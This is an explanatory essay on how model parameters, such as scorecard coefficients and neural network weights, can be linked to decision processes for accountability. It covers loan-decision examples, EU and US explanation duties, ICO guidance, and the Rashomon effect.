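# Linking model parameters to human decision-making processes for accountability: the methods and their validity

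## What is being linked, and three claims a link can make

When a bank's software decides on a loan, it combines facts about the applicant with a set of stored numbers, called parameters, and refuses the loan if the result doesn't meet a cutoff. A refused applicant usually wants to know which facts counted against her, how heavily, and whether they should have, as does a regulator or court that takes up her complaint. Statisticians, psychologists, economists and computer scientists have developed methods for answering such questions from the parameters. Each method relies on a link, meaning a claim that particular parameters correspond to particular parts of a decision process, and the methods differ considerably in how strong a link they can support.

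How much the applicant could learn from the parameters depends on the system. In a very simple invented example, every applicant starts with 40 points. The system adds half a point for each £1,000 of yearly income, subtracts one point for each £1,000 of debt and twelve for each payment missed in the last two years, and lends to anyone with 50 points or more. An applicant who earns £40,000, owes £10,000 and has missed two payments scores 40 + 20 − 10 − 24 = 26, and gets no loan. From the parameters, she can work out that she would have reached 50 with a clean payment record, but only 36 by paying off all her debt.

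She would be much worse off with a neural network that had learned the same job, because none of its internal values would be labelled "missed payments". *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) describes decision functions whose internal state can run to millions of interdependent values.

### Parameters and activations

A parameter is a number set during training or fitting. For the points system, a statistician might have used the records of earlier borrowers to choose the values that best separated those who repaid from those who did not. Statisticians call these values regression coefficients. Each can serve as a decision weight, a number for how strongly one attribute of a case affects the decision.

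A neural network passes information through layers of small processing units, and each connection between units has a strength, which engineers call a weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, when a model makes mistakes during training, an algorithm adjusts the strength of various connections so that the model does better. No one sets a value for missed payments by hand. The four-layer language model that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) took apart in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* has 67 million parameters, and they call it small.

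An activation is a number the network computes from one particular input on the way to an output. In the points system, the −12 is a parameter, and the −24 it produced for this applicant acts as an activation. The −12 stays the same for the next applicant, but the number it produces can be different. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) describes activations as representing information, and weights as reading that information, transforming it and writing new information for later layers to use. For accountability, the parameters are like the bank's standing policy and the activations are like the file on one case, and explaining a single refusal requires both.

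### Decision processes, and who has to answer for them

A decision process is the series of steps by which information about a case becomes a decision. People disagree about where it starts and stops. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) draw on English administrative law and treat an automated decision as a process that involves both people and technology and runs from commissioning the system to the effects of its decisions and any later investigation. They note that problems often originate outside the model, in the purpose it is used for or in a bad assumption about its use. A link covers only the part of the process inside the software, so studying the parameters will not reveal that the bank's form has no suitable box for self-employed income.

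"Accountability" also needs a definition, because people use it for almost anything good. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, gave the narrow definition that much of the AI literature has since adopted. He defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. Bovens includes the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is only providing information. Transparency alone does not meet his definition, because it doesn't require any particular body to scrutinise what is disclosed. A bank that published its points table on a website would be transparent, but it would be accountable only if somebody could question the table and act on the answer.

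Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies this to AI, with bank loans among his examples. In his version, the forum questions a responsible person or organisation about the AI, and the forum's judgement and sanctions can lead to changes in the system. *Follow the Norm* (2026) explains that the AI itself is not the responsible party because AI systems are not persons with moral standing, though users increasingly treat them as if they were. So in the loan case, the bank answers to the forum, perhaps along with the firm that sold it the software.

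Parameters can help the bank explain a decision, but they help much less with justifying it. A weight of −12 shows that missed payments counted, but not whether they should have. *LAAF* (2026), which sets out an accountability framework for applications built on language models, treats accountability as broader than interpretability. Its definition requires an actor, a forum, standards, a process for calling the actor to explain, and implications for the actor. If any of these is missing, it holds, the accountability relation fails.

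Writers on responsibility also link systems to human decisions in another sense. *Meaningful human control* (2021) proposes that, for any consequence of a system's actions, the human decisions that led to it should be readily identifiable, including those of designers and users. This tracing establishes who is accountable for the twelve points, but not how the points produced a refusal.

### Three claims

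Suppose the bank replaces its points table with a neural network, and an analyst reports that missed payments "have a weight of −12" in the network's decisions. The analyst could mean any of three claims, which need very different amounts of evidence.

At a minimum, it could mean that a formula containing the −12 predicts what the network will decide. This is a summary claim, which says that the parameters predict the system's decisions in a compact form. It is fairly easy to check. The analyst takes applications that weren't used to fit the formula, runs them through both the formula and the network, and counts how often the two agree. Psychologists have worked with formulas like this for decades. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, Hoffman (1960) used "paramorphic" for a formula that predicts judgments without showing how the judge reached them.

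A summary can be enough for some purposes. Mittelstadt and colleagues expect the subject of a decision to ask, among other things, what she could do differently to get a better outcome next time, and an accurate formula answers that question. But the formula has to be accurate for her altered application, which accuracy on past applicants does not guarantee. Few people in the bank's records may have two missed payments and no debt, so a formula fitted to those records could be wrong about an applicant who has used it to decide to pay off her debt. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) defines a model as intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how a change to one feature will change the output, and can reliably adjust that response.

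The analyst might be making a stronger claim, that the network contains a step that detects missed payments and counts them against the applicant. This is a mechanism claim, the claim that the parameters correspond to steps the system itself carries out. Agreement in decisions is no longer enough to establish the claim, because different processes can produce the same decisions.

For example, suppose a lender knows only two things about each applicant: whether she has missed a payment and whether her debts are high. System A deducts one point for each and refuses anyone who loses a point or more. System B first checks for a missed payment and, if it finds one, refuses the applicant without checking her debts. Otherwise, it checks her debts and refuses her if they are high. The two systems make the same decision for all four possible kinds of applicant. But if an applicant with a missed payment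 and high debts asks whether her debts counted against her, the answer is yes under A and no under B, which never read them. Collecting more decisions can't show which system the lender used, because there are no other kinds of applicant to try.

The ratio between the two weights is also not identifiable from the decisions, which means that they do not fix it uniquely. If A took off three points for a missed payment and one for high debts, with the same rule for refusal, all four decisions would stay the same. Anyone who had only the decisions would therefore have no basis for telling the applicant that missed payments mattered three times as much as debt. Access to the scores as well as the decisions would settle the ratio, but it would not show that the system does any addition, because a lookup table containing the four scores would give identical output.

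So evidence for a mechanism claim has to come from inside the system. Someone can read the steps in ordinary code, but to study a network, researchers change a part and watch what happens. This is called ablation when the change removes or shrinks the part. Bushnaq and colleagues reason that if a network does not use certain parameters on a given input, researchers should be able to ablate them for that input without harming the output. The results of an ablation still need careful interpretation. If the debt rule is removed from the toy systems, A and B both still refuse the applicant with both marks against her. Only A's running total changes, from two points lost to one. Someone who watched only the final decision would conclude that debt played no part in either system.

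A more basic worry is that a large network may not have separable steps to find. Bushnaq and colleagues say they start without strong presuppositions about what a "mechanism" is, but they assume that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms equally on every input, since otherwise nobody could divide it into functional units. They also note that one would first have to accept philosophically that such mechanisms exist in networks beyond toy examples.

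Finally, the analyst might say that the network weighs missed payments the way an experienced loan officer does. This is a human-likeness claim, meaning that the system carries out the same steps people use to decide. It requires everything the mechanism claim does, and the same problem arises with people. A loan officer's decisions don't reveal her steps either, because two officers with identical records could be working differently, one like A and the other like B. To establish the claim, the analyst needs good evidence about the network's steps, good evidence about the officers' steps, and a comparison that could have shown that they differ.

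There are reasons to doubt that a model's parameters can be linked to human decision-making. Weld and Bansal observe that an AI system can make fewer mistakes than people overall and still make some that no person would make. They give the example of an image recogniser that changes its answer from "panda" to "gibbon" after an alteration too small for a viewer to see. Cobbe and colleagues list the mismatch between machine learning's mathematics and human reasoning as a separate source of opacity, which prevents even technically literate readers from understanding a model.

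Most demands for an account of a loan decision do not need the human-likeness claim. A bank could perhaps justify a process that no loan officer would ever follow. But word choice tends to imply human-likeness. Once a report states that the system "considered" the applicant's debts, a reader will picture someone considering them, though the analyst may have tested only how often a formula's predictions were correct.

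### Three sources of parameters

Which claim an analyst can reasonably make also depends on where the parameters came from.

The points table is a simple model that the bank itself deploys. The software multiplies and adds its coefficients directly, so a mechanism claim about the arithmetic needs almost no further evidence. Weld and Bansal credit such models with transparency and veracity, since a user can in theory see exactly what the model is doing. The meaning of a coefficient is less certain. When two attributes are correlated and the records contain only one, a learning algorithm will add the missing attribute's signal to the coefficient of the recorded one. If people who lose their jobs tend to miss payments, and the bank never recorded job losses, some of those twelve points are really for losing a job.

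If the bank runs a network instead, the analyst can estimate a fitted decision model from the network's choices without examining its internals. This is a simple model with parameters that reproduce those choices as well as possible. The approach works on anything that makes decisions, including loan officers, but the parameters belong to the analyst's model rather than to whatever made the decisions. Weld and Bansal accept that an explanation of this type inherently differs from the way the AI system operates, and they ask how a user could then trust that it hides nothing important.

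Mittelstadt and colleagues compare such models with Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Experts who know where the approximation fails can use it safely, but a lay person who is told that it explains how the system works may be misled. They describe a trade-off between a model's simplicity, the range of cases it covers and its accuracy over that range. They also borrow the philosopher Mary Hesse's division of a model's properties into those that match the thing modelled, those that do not, and those not yet known to do either. When a fitted −12 predicts well, it is still unknown whether it matches anything in the mechanism. The fit supports a summary claim, and any stronger claim needs another kind of evidence.

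That leaves the weights of the deployed network. These are the numbers that produced the refusal, so in principle they can support a mechanism claim about it, but they are hard to divide into meaningful parts. Bushnaq and colleagues note that the obvious candidates, such as single neurons or whole layers, do not always match individual interpretable computations, and that the parameters together form one long vector with no obvious division. Cao and colleagues add that a weight matrix, the grid of numbers that turns one set of activations into the next, can generally be decomposed in many ways.

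A small case shows what is at stake. Imagine a matrix that passes an applicant's income and debt along unchanged:

$$
\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}
=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}
=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}
$$

The middle expression has one part that uses income and another that uses debt. The expression on the right has one part that uses income plus debt and another that uses income minus debt. Both add up to the same matrix and give the same output for every applicant, so we can't tell from the matrix alone whether the network "compares income with debt" at this point.

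Researchers therefore add further constraints. Bushnaq and colleagues look for parts such that any one input requires as few as possible and the rest can be ablated in any combination. Cao and colleagues tie each part to the activations it reads or writes. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a whole model, the one with 67 million parameters. In their main comparison of methods, Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in each of three larger models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B, with about eight billion parameters. All four are language models, and neither study decomposed a network that decides on loans.

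## What laws and auditors ask an explanation to show

Before choosing a method, an analyst needs to know which claim the explanation has to support, and for many decisions the law largely settles this. Most legal duties appear to require a correct account of what led to the particular decision, and few if any require a system that thinks as people do. However, these duties tend to refer to what the system actually did, while some of the explanations that courts and regulators suggest could rest on a summary claim.

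### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations in the EU use personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The recitals, which introduce the regulation and guide its interpretation, give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

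Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Neither article contains the word "explanation", which appears only in the recital. The Court of Justice of the European Union nonetheless held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated decision works and of its result.

The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. The agency owed her an explanation even though the operator had turned her down, because the Court had held in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment that producing a score can itself be an automated decision when another company draws strongly on it.

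Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". This statement about decision weights is short and easy to understand. But the score showed very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had apparently found her not creditworthy enough for a bill of €10 a month. If the Vienna court that referred the case is right about this, the explanation failed even as a summary, because it pointed to the opposite decision.

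In 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the agency's explanation was not good enough. The city authority responsible for enforcing that ruling then decided that the agency had met its obligation, although the agency had told CK nothing more. When CK challenged this, the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the agency would have to disclose. The expert wanted CK to have her own data, the formula, the value the agency had assigned to her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. For the applicant in the invented points system, this would mean her income, debt and missed payments, the equation, and the figures +20, −10 and −24.

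The expert also wanted CK to see a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The list would have let her check whether the formula produced the agency's scores.

The Court of Justice took a different approach. It held that the agency must concisely and intelligibly explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The Court also held that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining, and that the person must be able to understand which of her data the system used.

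The Court did suggest that a national court could find a simpler explanation sufficient, one that tells the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. An accurate summary supports such a statement, even if nobody knows how the system works inside.

Such a statement may not always meet the rest of the judgment. Under either toy lender, System A or System B, an applicant with a missed payment and high debts would be advised that fixing one problem would change nothing and fixing both would get her the loan. But only A used her debt record. If she knew only how the result would vary, she couldn't tell which of her data the system had used, and the Court requires that she be able to understand this.

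The question is harder still for a neural network, because every field on the form normally enters the calculation, including fields that hardly affect the result, and the Court did not set a threshold for when a field counts as "used". The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must also be able to understand how the system used her data. The press release does not bind the Court, and the corresponding sentence of the judgment mentions only which data were used, but the phrase "procedure and principles" probably covers how they were used as well.

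The Vienna court worried that if CK could not verify the explanation, any company could supply a false one. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list, but held that a company claiming trade secrets, or wanting to protect other people's data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. So a judge may need the formula to check the explanation CK receives, even if the formula itself would be a poor explanation for her.

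The Court also held that the agency must account for the difference between the result it reported to CK and the actual profiling result. The Court of Justice left the Vienna court to apply these rulings to her case, because in such references it interprets EU law but doesn't decide the dispute.

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing. If a loan officer reads the score and then makes a real decision of her own to refuse the loan, Article 22 probably does not apply. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of these cases. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, says the person affected can obtain clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must provide this explanation. The provider that developed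 the system does not answer the person's request, but it must give the deployer the information needed to do so.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects in which the deployer used a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR will probably remain the main route to an explanation for fully automated refusals.

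Explaining the system's "role" requires facts about the bank as well as the software, such as whether the officer saw the applicant's file or only the score, and how often officers overrule the score. The model's parameters don't contain these facts. A summary that is accurate for cases like the applicant's might be enough to explain the "main elements" of the decision, but a court could read that phrase more strictly, particularly if it borrowed the words "actually applied" from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

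The date on which Article 86 applies depends on how one reads *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, through which the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. The Omnibus postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the rules on high-risk systems, but the postponement does not mention Article 86. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date on which the act became generally applicable. The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, reads the Omnibus as leaving the date unchanged for any obligation it does not specifically address. On that reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026.

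But Article 86 depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. A loan applicant probably cannot make much use of the right before then. This is an inference from how the provisions fit together, as the Omnibus does not say it explicitly.

Some applicants may have to wait longer, because under the Omnibus the act covers high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. On a plain reading, a bank that installs a scoring network in 2027 and does not significantly change its design would not have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

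### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law imposes a narrower duty, specific to credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a creditor that refuses an applicant must give her its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B has long required specific reasons, including the principal ones, so telling her that her score was too low is not enough. The official commentary on the regulation requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the creditor considered or scored, but it does not require the creditor to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

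The applicant in the points system might therefore receive a notice that lists "missed payments" and perhaps "level of debt". The notice need not include the −12 or state that a clean record would have changed the outcome. In that respect, it gives her less information than the Court of Justice would require.

The stated reasons must still be accurate. If the lender ran System B and refused an applicant at the missed-payment check, "level of debt" would be a false reason, even though a formula that included debt could predict all of B's decisions. The notice must make a claim about the system's mechanism, but only about which factors the system considered and which mattered most. A creditor that uses a points table can rank the factors from the coefficients. A creditor that uses a neural network and takes its reasons from a fitted decision model has to show that the network also uses the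 model's factors.

Current guidance gives such a creditor little help. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer credit, addressed adverse action notices, which tell applicants about a refusal. It stated that creditors using complex algorithms must give specific reasons, like all other creditors. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault's summary, this includes creditors that use AI or machine learning in any aspect of their credit decisions. A later circular, 2023-03, dealt with creditors' use of the CFPB's sample forms for these notices.

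The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents it withdrew that day, according to the National Consumer Law Center (2025). The law firm Venable, in *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), quotes the official notice, which described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" because the CFPB intended to keep reviewing which documents to retain.

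Withdrawing the circulars did not repeal the act or the regulation they interpreted. The National Consumer Law Center advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn interpretations in consumer litigation. But creditors no longer have a current statement from the regulator about how the duty applies to complex models, which matters most to those whose models are hardest to explain.

### The UK regulator's types of explanation

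Guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) on explaining AI decisions gives more technical detail than any of these laws. It distinguishes six types of explanation. The rationale explanation covers how the system reached its result. The others cover who is responsible, what data went into the decision, how the organisation made it fair, how safely and accurately the system performs, and what impact it has.

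A link between parameters and decisions matters mainly for the rationale explanation. The ICO's *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information* describes deriving this explanation as looking "under the hood" and notes that the result can also help with the fairness and safety explanations. It distinguishes local explanations, which cover a single result, from global ones, which describe how the model behaves across all its results. In the points system, the −24 belongs in a local explanation of one refusal, and the −12 in a global explanation of the bank's policy.

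For models that people can't readily interpret, the ICO lets an organisation use a supplementary tool, such as a simpler model that imitates the opaque one, if the tool gives a "reliable, accurate and close approximation" of the logic behind the system's behaviour. The organisation must also tell the people who receive decisions that the tool does not give a full picture. Such an explanation is a summary claim, and the warning partly addresses the concern of Mittelstadt and colleagues that lay people will mistake an approximation for the real workings.

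The ICO would prefer lenders to use models that don't need the approximation. It advises that the strict standards for justifying credit and loan decisions "largely dictate" fully transparent systems, and it recommends interpretable models wherever the data describe people's demographic characteristics or behaviour. It lists eleven techniques as broadly interpretable, including linear regression and decision trees, but cautions that some become harder to interpret as the number of inputs grows. It lists four techniques as broadly "black box", including neural networks.

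A transparent model can be built with help from an opaque one. The ICO found that some banks and insurers use interpretable models for customers' decisions while running opaque "challenger" models on the same data. The challenger may help to choose or combine the inputs of the model that decides. Suppose a bank used a neural network to replace "missed payments" with a combined measure of payment habits. The bank could state exactly how many points the new measure took off an applicant's score, but it might struggle to explain what the measure meant. The ICO expects organisations to document this use of challengers and to record which attribute each combined input represents.

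This is all guidance on complying with the law, not law itself. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended UK data protection law, and its data protection provisions are now in force.

### What regulators can demand for themselves

An applicant needs an explanation she can follow, but a regulator can hire experts and so can ask for much more. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can obtain from a company all the information they need for their tasks. The Omnibus gives further powers to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises parts of the AI Act. The office may order companies to give it access to their AI systems and to provide related explanations, and it may appoint independent experts and auditors to help. A company that supplies incorrect or misleading information can face a fine.

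In Bovens's terms, the AI Office is a forum that can question the actor and impose consequences. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the office covers only systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and systems that are part of very large online platforms. National authorities would normally oversee a scoring network that a bank trained for itself.

These powers do not come with a fixed standard for what counts as an explanation. The regulator chooses what to request, and could request the evidence behind a claim about a model's internal mechanism, such as the results of ablation experiments. Whether looking inside models in this way makes anyone more accountable is disputed.

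### Whether any duty requires human-likeness

None of these duties requires a system to reach decisions by the same steps as people. The GDPR's right to human intervention lets the applicant have a person review the decision, but it does not require the software to have followed the same reasoning as that person.

The ICO comes closest. It wants affected people to receive "plausible, accurate, and easily understandable" accounts of the logic behind a result, and people may well find an account plausible because it resembles their own thinking. In its example of a credit system that uses GPS location data, the lender must record what the data indicate about the applicant and should be able to show how location might be a factor in evidence-based reasoning. This tests whether a person could defend using the input, but a system could pass and still combine its inputs in a way that no loan officer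 would.

Aiming only for plausibility is also risky. "Equal weighting" sounds fair and sensible, and CK might have believed it if the score she received had not contradicted the refusal. An analyst preparing an explanation under any of these duties should therefore care more about whether it identifies what the system used than whether it sounds human.

| Duty | Who can ask | What the explanation must show | Claim it needs |
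|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | A person subject to a solely automated decision with significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied, including which of her data the system used | Mechanism, in outline; a summary can support a statement of what would have changed the result |
| AI Act Article 86 | A person significantly affected by a decision that used an Annex III high-risk system | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements | Probably summary for the main elements; the system's role also needs evidence about the organisation |
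| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | An applicant whom a creditor has refused | Specific principal reasons, drawn from factors the creditor actually considered | Mechanism, limited to which factors counted and which mattered most |
| ICO rationale explanation (guidance) | A person who receives an AI-assisted decision | The logic behind the result, or a close approximation with its limits disclosed | Summary for opaque models; mechanism for interpretable ones |
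| AI Office orders under the Omnibus | The AI Office | Whatever access and explanations the office orders | Depends on the order; can extend to mechanism |

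## Reading decision weights from the coefficients of a simple model

A bank can meet most of these duties fairly easily if its deployed system is itself a simple formula, such as a linear model, a logistic regression or a points table, because the decision weights are written into the software. But the weights alone do not determine which reasons the bank should give a refused applicant. They can also be hard to defend, since quite different weights would often have predicted just as well.

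### What the formula fixes

A linear model multiplies each input by its coefficient and adds up the results, along with a constant. A points table, or scorecard, is a linear model with whole-number coefficients and usually few inputs. Logistic regression adds one more step, which converts the total $z$, called the logit, into a probability $p$:

$$
z = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}
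$$

Suppose the invented bank replaces its points table with this logistic regression:

$$
z = 0.4 + 0.8\,\text{income} - 1.1\,\text{debt} - 0.6\,\text{missed payments}
$$

The bank has standardised the inputs, so 0 is the average applicant's value and each unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely applicants differ. This makes the coefficients roughly comparable. Without standardisation, recording debt in pounds instead of thousands of pounds would make the debt coefficient a thousand times smaller without changing any decisions. The bank lends if the approval probability is at least 50%, which means a logit of at least 0.

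An applicant's income is 0.5 standard deviations below average, her debt is 1.2 standard deviations above average, and her number of missed payments is 1 standard deviation above average. Her logit is 0.4 − 0.40 − 1.32 − 0.60 = −1.92. That gives an approval probability of about 13%, and the bank refuses her.

The −1.1 is an exact fact about how the system computed this result. If her debt were one standard deviation lower and nothing else changed, her logit would rise by exactly 1.1, as would any other applicant's. But the effect on the probability varies from person to person. Cutting her missed payments to the average would raise her chance by 8 points, from 13% to 21%. An applicant who is average in every respect has a 60% chance, and one standard deviation more of missed payments would lower that by 15 points. So the bank can state a single weight that applies to everyone only on the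 logit scale, which few applicants will understand.

### Why the stated reason can change

To rank its reasons, the bank has to compare the applicant with somebody. Each input's contribution is its coefficient multiplied by the gap between her value $x_j$ and the value $r_j$ of whoever serves as the reference point:

$$
c_j = b_j\,(x_j - r_j)
$$

The bank might use an average applicant, at (0, 0, 0) for income, debt and missed payments, or a typical approved applicant, at (0.5, −0.3, 0) in this example.

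| Input | Coefficient | Her value | Contribution against the average applicant | Contribution against a typical approved applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Debt | −1.1 | 1.2 | −1.32 | −1.65 |
| Missed payments | −0.6 | 1 | −0.60 | −0.60 |

Debt is the first reason whichever comparison the bank uses. The second reason is missed payments if the bank compares her with the average applicant, and income if it compares her with a typical approved applicant. Neither answer is false, even though the model and the applicant are the same in both cases.

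Weld and Bansal draw on psychological research to argue that an explanation answers the question "why this rather than that?", and that it will not satisfy the person who asked if it addresses the wrong alternative. A refused applicant probably wants to know why she was treated differently from people who got the loan, which favours comparing her with approved applicants.

Under the official commentary on Regulation B, published as the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, American lenders may compare an applicant's scores with the average scores of all applicants or with those of applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. They may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

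These two comparisons can also disagree. Suppose the people who only just pass have, on average, an income of 0.3, debt of 0.5 and missed payments of 0. Our applicant loses 0.64 on income and 0.60 on missed payments compared with them, so income comes second again. A lender that gives only two reasons could therefore change one of them by switching between two methods that the commentary accepts. Listing all three inputs would avoid the problem here, but a lender with thirty inputs couldn't list them all, because the commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant.

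### What a coefficient leaves out

People often read a large coefficient as a sign that an input is important, which is risky when inputs are correlated. Suppose the bank starts to record missed card payments and missed utility bills separately, and in its records the two always rise and fall together. Coefficients of −0.6 and 0 then give every past applicant the same logit as −0.3 and −0.3, or as −1.0 and +0.4. If the bank's software uses −0.3 for each, both inputs rank below income when it compares our applicant with the average, even though her payment history costs her as much as before. If it uses −1.0 and +0.4, it rewards people for missing utility bills. (Odd signs like this, which can come from what statisticians call suppressor variables, cause more trouble when an analyst fits a formula to someone else's judgments.)

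Real inputs are seldom perfectly correlated, but weaker correlations cause a milder version of the same problem. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Leo Breiman (2001) examined records of 155 hepatitis patients with 19 variables each. In a logistic regression that predicted survival, two variables looked the most important because their coefficients were the largest relative to their uncertainty. When he refitted the regression with only those two, its error rate rose from 17.4% to 22.9%, so the other variables together had evidently contributed a good deal.

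A coefficient also doesn't show causation in the world, since it can include the effect of something missing from the records, as with the unrecorded job losses. Weld and Bansal describe a model of pneumonia deaths in which a history of asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk, probably because asthma patients typically received prompt and aggressive treatment. The model was accurate on test data, but it would have badly underestimated the danger to an asthma patient who hadn't received that care.

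Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that a model can be perfectly interpretable and have no causal meaning. Her example is a model that predicts future crimes from past crimes, which do not cause them. Similarly, our applicant can tell from the −1.1 that paying off debt would raise her score, but not that it would make her a safer borrower.

Finally, the coefficients don't explain the cutoff. If the bank lent to anyone with a probability of at least 10%, our applicant would have her loan and every coefficient would be the same. Someone at the bank had to decide how many bad loans to risk to avoid turning away good customers, and an account of the decision that covers only the weights leaves out that choice.

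The cutoff matters just as much in RisCanvi, a logistic regression that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to assess whether inmates will reoffend. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, tested it on people released in 2019. RisCanvi failed to flag 84% of those who later returned to prison under a new sentence and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. A lower cutoff would have flagged more people in both groups without changing any coefficient.

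### The Rashomon effect

Even a bank that describes its formula perfectly may struggle to justify using that formula instead of another. Many different models often predict about equally well, which Breiman called the "Rashomon effect" after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. An analyst looking for the best five inputs out of 30 has about 140,000 combinations to choose from, and generally many of them have errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman wrote out three such possible equations. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another.

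Researchers now call the group of near-equal models a Rashomon set. If $L(h)$ is the error of model $h$, $h^*$ is the best model available and $\epsilon$ is the extra error that someone is willing to accept, the set is

$$
\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{\,h : L(h) \le L(h^*) + \epsilon\,\}
$$

When the set is large, a small change in the data can affect which member the fitting procedure picks. An earlier researcher had identified four variables as important in the hepatitis data. According to Breiman, the statisticians Diaconis and Efron then ran a similar selection on 500 bootstrap samples, each made by drawing patients at random from the original data, with repeats. None of the four variables was selected in more than 60% of the samples.

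Guidotti and Ruggieri (2018), in *Assessing the Stability of Interpretable Models*, tested this more systematically. They took ten public datasets, including one on credit, with between 208 and about 581,000 records. For each dataset and type of model, they trained 50 models, each on a different nine-tenths of the data. They repeated this with three methods of selecting inputs beforehand and three methods of rebalancing the records. They measured stability by how much the inputs used by each pair of models overlapped.

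Linear models were the most stable on this measure. On a census dataset, the correlation between the sets of inputs they used was always very close to 1, no matter how the researchers prepared the data. Decision trees, which reach a result through a branching series of tests, were among the least stable.

This result offers limited reassurance because the researchers counted an input as used if its coefficient was not zero, and two of their three linear methods rarely set a coefficient to exactly zero. Those models therefore had little room to differ. The researchers also compared how inputs ranked by coefficient size in each model, which matters more for the list of reasons given to an applicant. These rankings were generally more stable with the lasso, which drops many inputs, than with ridge regression, which keeps nearly all of them.

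The linear models were also the least accurate, but the study didn't include logistic regression and mostly used the software's default settings, so this is weak evidence about a carefully built scorecard. Guidotti and Ruggieri recommend a "stability impact assessment", in which analysts vary the design choices and examine how much the model's structure changes.

Singh and Castillo examined whether different coefficients also lead to different decisions. They assembled records of 17,542 releases from Catalan prisons and trained scorecards on the 43 inputs that RisCanvi uses. They required every coefficient to be zero or positive, so that an adverse factor could never lower someone's risk score. They then selected 78 scorecards with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between demographic groups.

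The 78 scorecards mostly made the same predictions despite their widely varying coefficients. For the 1,881 people released in 2019, two randomly chosen scorecards gave the same prediction 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of the people. For most inmates, the choice of scorecard would not have changed the prediction but could well have changed the reasons given for it. An inmate might have learned that his age at first offence counted most, when an equally good scorecard would have flagged him mainly for something else.

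For the remaining 30% or so, at least one of the 78 scorecards would have given a different answer. Singh and Castillo note that studies of other datasets have often found much more disagreement, and suggest that their own extra requirements may have narrowed the range of models. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) reports that data preparation also strongly affects how many near-equal models exist and how differently they behave.

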